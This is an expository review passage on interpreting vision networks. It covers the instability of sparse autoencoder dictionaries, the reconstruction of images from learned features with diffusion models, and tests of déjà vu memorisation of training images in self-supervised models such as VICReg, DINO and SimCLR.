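Training a sparse autoencoder again on the same features can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed the random starting weights of an autoencoder trained on a language model's features, and only 30% of the entries in a dictionary of 131,000 reappeared. If the dictionary showed what the network had learned, the entries should have stayed the same. Paulo and Belrose regard such a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the features rather than a list of what the model uses.

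Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in DINOv2. They paired the entries of two dictionaries D and D′ in the way that makes them most similar, and defined stability as the average cosine over the n pairs:

stability = max over pairings of (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎),

where p(i) is the partner of entry i. For TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, stability was 0.54. The paper's rough interpretation is that half the entries reappear and the other half are new. But the average would also be about 0.54 if every entry had turned by 57 degrees and none had truly reappeared.

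The paper's remedy is an archetypal dictionary, in which every entry is a weighted average of real feature vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. To keep this manageable, the method averages 32,000 cluster centres instead of hundreds of millions of patch vectors. A relaxed version lets each entry deviate slightly from such an average.

| Dictionary for DINOv2 | Variation explained (%) | Stability |
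|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a penalty | 83.9 | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5 | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorisation, an older method | 55.5 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3 | 0.93 |

The relaxed version is almost as accurate as TopK and far more stable. Fel and colleagues used an archetypal dictionary to study DINOv2. But stability alone doesn't make a dictionary correct, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary list would score 1. Training also starts from the cluster centres instead of random directions in the published outline of the code, which would make separate runs more alike.

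Tests against known answers are therefore more convincing. *Archetypal SAE* compared dictionary entries with the directions that classifiers use for their classes. For a vision transformer and a dictionary of 32,000 entries, the average cosine between a class direction and its closest entry was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for the relaxed version. The researchers also made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own sparse feature. The relaxed version again did best, but the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were kinds of object, and nobody knows that number for real photographs.

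Dictionaries can also differ because researchers train them on different quantities. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) compared dictionaries trained on the feature vectors of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with dictionaries trained on "centroids", its proposed alternative to feature vectors. The centroid dictionaries matched more closely between the two models. This favours centroids if DINOv3 refines the concepts of DINOv2, as the paper assumes.

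### If the features are not sparse

Even a stable dictionary relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents many more concepts than it has units, and each concept is a direction. The directions are assumed to be nearly perpendicular, with only a few active at once. A sparse autoencoder will return a list of directions even if the hypothesis is false.

A sparse autoencoder can split one continuous property into many dictionary entries. Suppose hue moves the features around a circle and the autoencoder may use only one entry at a time. Twelve evenly spaced entries explain at least 93% of the variation, and 36 explain at least 99%. People could name the entries "orange", "yellow" and so on, but the number of entries would depend on the size of the dictionary, not on how many properties the network represents.

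Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2 departs from the hypothesis in several ways. The dictionary entries started out random and became less perpendicular to one another during training. Some pairs, such as the entries for white and black shirts, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Three sparse features that encoded position were active across the whole dataset.

They propose that each feature vector is instead a sum of several weighted averages of landmarks. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. Attention in a vision transformer produces such sums because each of a layer's parallel attention heads outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds up the results.

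In support, Fel and colleagues reconstructed each image's vectors from about ten landmarks, as accurately as with the sparse autoencoder. The comparison gives the landmarks an advantage, because the researchers fitted a new set to every image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. They call their evidence preliminary and say that other arrangements could produce the same patterns.

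If they are right, no method can recover the concepts from one layer's features alone. For example, the sum of a number from 0 to 1 and a number from 0 to 2 can be anything from 0 to 3. The same is true of the sum of two numbers from 0 to 1.5, so the sums alone can't show which pair of ranges produced them. Fel and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity generally affects sums of landmark regions in feature space. They suggest also using the attention weights and features from earlier layers, which may contain the information needed to separate the parts.

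## Reconstructing images from features: what is kept, discarded and memorised

Probes and unit labels only find concepts that someone listed in advance, and people have to name a sparse autoencoder's features before they can use them. Researchers can instead turn a feature vector back into an image and look at it. If the network has kept an animal's pose or the colour of the sky, the image may show it, even though nobody labelled either.

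### Several images from one vector

The simplest method is to train a decoder to predict a photograph's pixels from its features with the lowest squared error. Its output can mislead when the features lack information. Suppose they encode that there is a ball but not whether it is red or blue, and both colours are equally common. The squared error is lowest for the average of the RGB values for red, (255, 0, 0), and blue, (0, 0, 255). The decoder therefore outputs a purple ball, (127.5, 0, 127.5), and a viewer could easily conclude that the features encode purple.

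Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, avoid this by generating several images from the same vector. Some balls would then come out red and others blue, which shows that the features leave the colour open. They use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise:

1. Freeze the backbone f and compute the vector f(x) for each training photograph x.
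2. Add random noise ε to the photograph. Train the generator D to predict the noise from the noisy photograph and the vector, so that D(x + ε, f(x)) is as close as possible to ε.
3. Compute the vector of a new photograph. Start from pure noise and remove noise in steps, giving D the same vector each time, until an image appears.
4. Repeat step 3 with different starting noise.

None of this needs labels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which introduced I-JEPA, uses the same method and gives the usual interpretation that the features contain whatever the samples have in common and not what varies between them. Both parts of this interpretation have exceptions.

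### Backbone and projector

Bordes and colleagues trained separate generators for the backbones and projectors of DINO, SimCLR, VICReg and Barlow Twins, all built on ResNet-50. Samples from a backbone's representation closely resembled the original photograph, including the pose and size of the animal. Samples from the projector's embedding varied much more, and some showed a different class of object. Linear-probe accuracy was also 8 to 10 points lower on the embeddings than on the backbone representations.

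To find out what each vector had kept, they altered a photograph, computed its new vector and checked whether the samples changed in the same way. With DINO and SimCLR backbones, the samples showed changes in the object's size, the background's colours and whether the photograph was grey, but not vertical shifts. The embeddings, by contrast, seemed to keep the object's size but lose the background's colours and whether the photograph was grey.

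The backbone therefore keeps much of what the training loss rewards the network for ignoring, and the projector discards most of the information that is lost. This agrees with the rotation test on SimCLR and extends the result to properties that nobody had trained a probe for.

Barlow Twins was a partial exception. Samples from its backbone and projector looked similar except in colour, but linear-probe accuracy fell from 72.6% at the backbone to 62.9% at the projector. Information that a large generator can recover may be hard for a linear probe to use.

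### Self-supervised and supervised networks

Samples from a supervised ResNet-50 varied more than those from self-supervised backbones, especially in the background and the style of the object. This is expected, since training on labels does little to preserve details that don't help predict the class.

Both kinds of network kept the background's colours, whereas Ericsson and colleagues got poor colours from self-supervised features. This may be because Ericsson and colleagues used a deep image prior, which fits a new generator to each vector and does not learn from a collection of photographs. Bordes and colleagues also tried this method and got blurrier, less informative images than with a diffusion model. The diffusion model may be better at recovering colours from the features, but it could also be filling in likely ones.

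### What the generator adds

An ideal generator draws each image x with probability

p(x | h) ∝ p(x) if f(x) = h, and 0 otherwise,

where h is the feature vector and p(x) is how common the image is in the generator's training set. The samples therefore depend on the features and on what the generator learned about photographs in general.

Suppose the features encode "cow" and nothing about the background, and 90% of the cows in the training set stand on grass. The chance that seven samples all show grass is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A viewer who saw grass in all seven would wrongly conclude that the features encode it.

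A better test starts from an unusual photograph, such as a cow on sand. If the samples still show grass, the grass came from the generator. The altered photographs provide the same kind of test. A generator trained mostly on colour photographs is unlikely to produce grey ones by default, so grey samples are good evidence that the backbone encodes the lack of colour.

Bordes and colleagues also checked that the samples fit the features. They put each sample back through the network and ranked 50,000 validation images by how close their vectors were to the sample's. A rank of 1 means the original photograph was closest. The mean rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four self-supervised networks and 5.65 for the supervised one.

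This check supports the second half of the reading rule. When samples differ visibly and still have almost the same vector, the network barely distinguishes them. But a property that moves the vector only slightly could vary between samples and still be easy for a linear probe to detect. The supervised network's rank is poorer, so some of the variation in its samples may also come from the generator's errors. Bordes and colleagues think a small error changes the ranking more easily for this network, because supervised training gives images of one class similar vectors.

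The generator also needs to be trained on the kind of image it reconstructs. One trained on ImageNet did badly on the flat, coloured label maps of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. When Bordes and colleagues trained a new generator on such maps and kept the same DINO backbone, the samples almost matched the originals, so the features had contained the information. Someone studying microscope images would probably have to train a generator on them first.

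The method takes a lot of compute because every set of features needs its own generator. Comparing four backbones with their projectors took eight generators, and the I-JEPA team trained each of its generators for 300,000 steps.

### Pictures are harder to compare than scores

Reconstructed images are most useful when a score shows a problem but not its cause. Bordes and colleagues trained VICReg with cropping as the only alteration to the images. A linear probe reached 95% accuracy on the training images but only about 20% on new ones. Images generated from the features of a guitar photograph had the right colours but no guitar, which suggests that the network had learned to match crops by colour and ignored shape.

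They also generated images from VICReg's features at different stages of ordinary training. After one pass through the data, the features of a parrot image produced vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five passes, the shapes were clearer. This method can reveal such mix-ups without anyone having to define "parrot-coloured vehicle" as a concept beforehand. However, these are only a handful of examples, and viewers could disagree about what the samples share.

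In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) scored networks by how well images could be reconstructed from their features. For each network, they trained a squared-error decoder on 115,000 photographs, then used CLIP to measure how similar each reconstruction was to its original. They compared SigLIP, which learns only to match images with captions, with SigLIP2, which also learns to write captions, match views and fill in masked parts. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes tested, and they conclude that such tasks make a network keep more information about the image.

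The conclusion is plausible, although the two networks also learned from different sets of captions. The score is imperfect because CLIP may overlook differences that a person would notice. A high score also doesn't mean the features are useful, since raw pixels would get a perfect score.

Another of their experiments depends less on what the decoder fills in. They looked for a single matrix Q that maps each patch vector of a photograph to the corresponding vector of the same photograph with red and blue swapped. They required QQ = I, because swapping twice restores the original, and QᵀQ = I, which preserves lengths and angles. They fitted Q on 1,024 photographs and applied it to the features of new ones. The decoded images looked nearly the same as when they had swapped the colours in the pixels. A decoder that only filled in likely colours would not make a blue sky orange, so these features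 must encode colour, and regularly enough that one linear map can change it.

### Recognising a training image from its background

Reconstruction can also reveal information about individual training images. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) cropped a training photograph of a black swan to show only water. The image reconstructed from the network's features for this crop showed a black swan. Water alone suggests a water bird at most, so the network seemed to have memorised which object went with that particular patch of water. The researchers call this déjà vu memorisation.

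Some backgrounds do give the object away, as a basketball court does a basketball. The test therefore needs a control:

1. Divide ImageNet photographs into a target set, a reference set and a public set. Train one network on the target set and another, in the same way, on the reference set.
2. From a photograph in the target set, cut the largest crop that does not overlap the labelled object.
3. Find the 100 public images whose embeddings are closest to the crop's. Their most common class is the guess.
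4. Repeat step 3 with the reference network, which never received this photograph.

If both networks lead to the right class, the class can probably be inferred from the background. If only the target network does, the photograph counts as memorised. For VICReg after 1,000 passes through its training images, this happened for more than 15% of the photographs. For less than 5%, only the reference network was right, which must be due to chance. Meehan and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set.

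An attacker could also tell which guesses to trust. When Meehan and colleagues kept only the 1% of crops whose neighbours were most concentrated in a single class, nearly 95% of the guesses were right.

The pictures revealed details beyond the class. ImageNet has one class for badgers, but background crops from photographs of European and American badgers led to pictures of the correct species. Meehan and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they show that such memorisation occurs but not how often. The generated pictures are also less direct than they look, because the generator received the average representation of the five closest public images and drew a blend of them.

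### Quality scores that miss memorisation

The déjà vu score is the difference in accuracy between the two networks, each tested on the 20% of crops for which its neighbours agree most. It varied widely between methods with similar linear-probe accuracy:

| Training method | Déjà vu score (points) | Linear probe on the backbone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 59.4 |
| Supervised | 8.9 | 61.1 |
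| SimCLR | 10.0 | 54.1 |
| DINO | 14.5 | 55.7 |
| VICReg and Barlow Twins | 30 to 33 | 54 to 55 |

The gap between a probe's accuracy on training images and on new ones, a common sign of overfitting, did not track the effect either. Between 250 and 1,000 passes, VICReg's déjà vu score rose from under 10 to over 30, while the gap changed by only a few points. When the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 images, the gap fell by more than half and the déjà vu score stayed about the same. Raising the weight of VICReg's invariance term above its usual value of 25 greatly reduced memorisation and hardly affected the probe's accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have given a developer a reason to change it.

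All the déjà vu scores in the table come from projector embeddings. The effect nearly disappeared in VICReg's backbone, so discarding the projector would remove most of the risk there, but in SimCLR it was about as strong in the backbone as in the projector. Using only SimCLR's backbone, Meehan and colleagues still retrieved pictures of dams from a patch of plain water in a photograph of a dam.

### Public and larger models

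Retraining a large public model just to obtain a reference network is rarely practical. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, replace the reference network with a simpler classifier that learns to guess the object from the background. They found that public versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, pretrained on all of ImageNet, memorised less than versions trained on 300,000 of its images. They suggest that a larger training set helps the networks generalise. This explanation does not fit well with the flat scores between 100,000 and 500,000 images. The public models may also have been trained with different settings, which affect the score.

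The new test is more reliable for whole models than for single photographs. Different reference methods gave similar overall accuracy but agreed on only about 40% of individual images, so whether a given photograph counts as memorised depends heavily on which reference method is used.

Networks that learn from captions also memorise. In *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (2024), Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri found that such models retain objects from training images that neither the caption nor general correlations would suggest. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this for a CLIP model trained on 40 million images. They used each caption to guess the ten most likely objects in its image, once with CLIP and once with a language model that had never been given the images. The share of images on which CLIP's guesses were more precise than the language model's was about 7 percentage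 points larger than the share on which they were less precise. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that randomising the caption text during training reduces the effect considerably with little loss of performance.

Déjà vu tests need labelled objects and work best for methods that train on crops. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, propose a score without these limits. They train networks f with an image x and networks g without it, and compare how far apart each places two altered views x′ and x″:

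m(x) = average distance between g(x′) and g(x″) − average distance between f(x′) and f(x″).

The score is high if training on the image brought its views much closer together. Unusual images had the highest scores. Wang and colleagues report that memorisation improves performance on later tasks, including segmentation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the VICReg result, because their score rises whenever training brings the views closer together, while the déjà vu test counts only cases where a background reveals the object. Their score doesn't show what the network memorised about the image.

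Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) found in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* that memorisation is not confined to the last layers. They applied a version of the score that runs from 0 to 1 to each layer of a small ResNet trained with SimCLR, and the average rose gradually from 0.09 in the first layer to 0.31 in the last. Many single units in self-supervised networks were also unusually sensitive to one training image, whereas units in supervised networks were more often sensitive to a whole class. A unit that responds to one particular photograph might well get no label from network dissection.

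The largest DINOv3 model is far bigger than any network in these experiments. *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports that its pretraining set contains 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. Meehan and colleagues found more memorisation in larger networks, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues found less in networks with more training data. DINOv3 is larger and was trained on more data, so we can't predict from these results how much it has memorised. Measuring this with the simpler déjà vu test would require a sample of its training images with the objects in them labelled.
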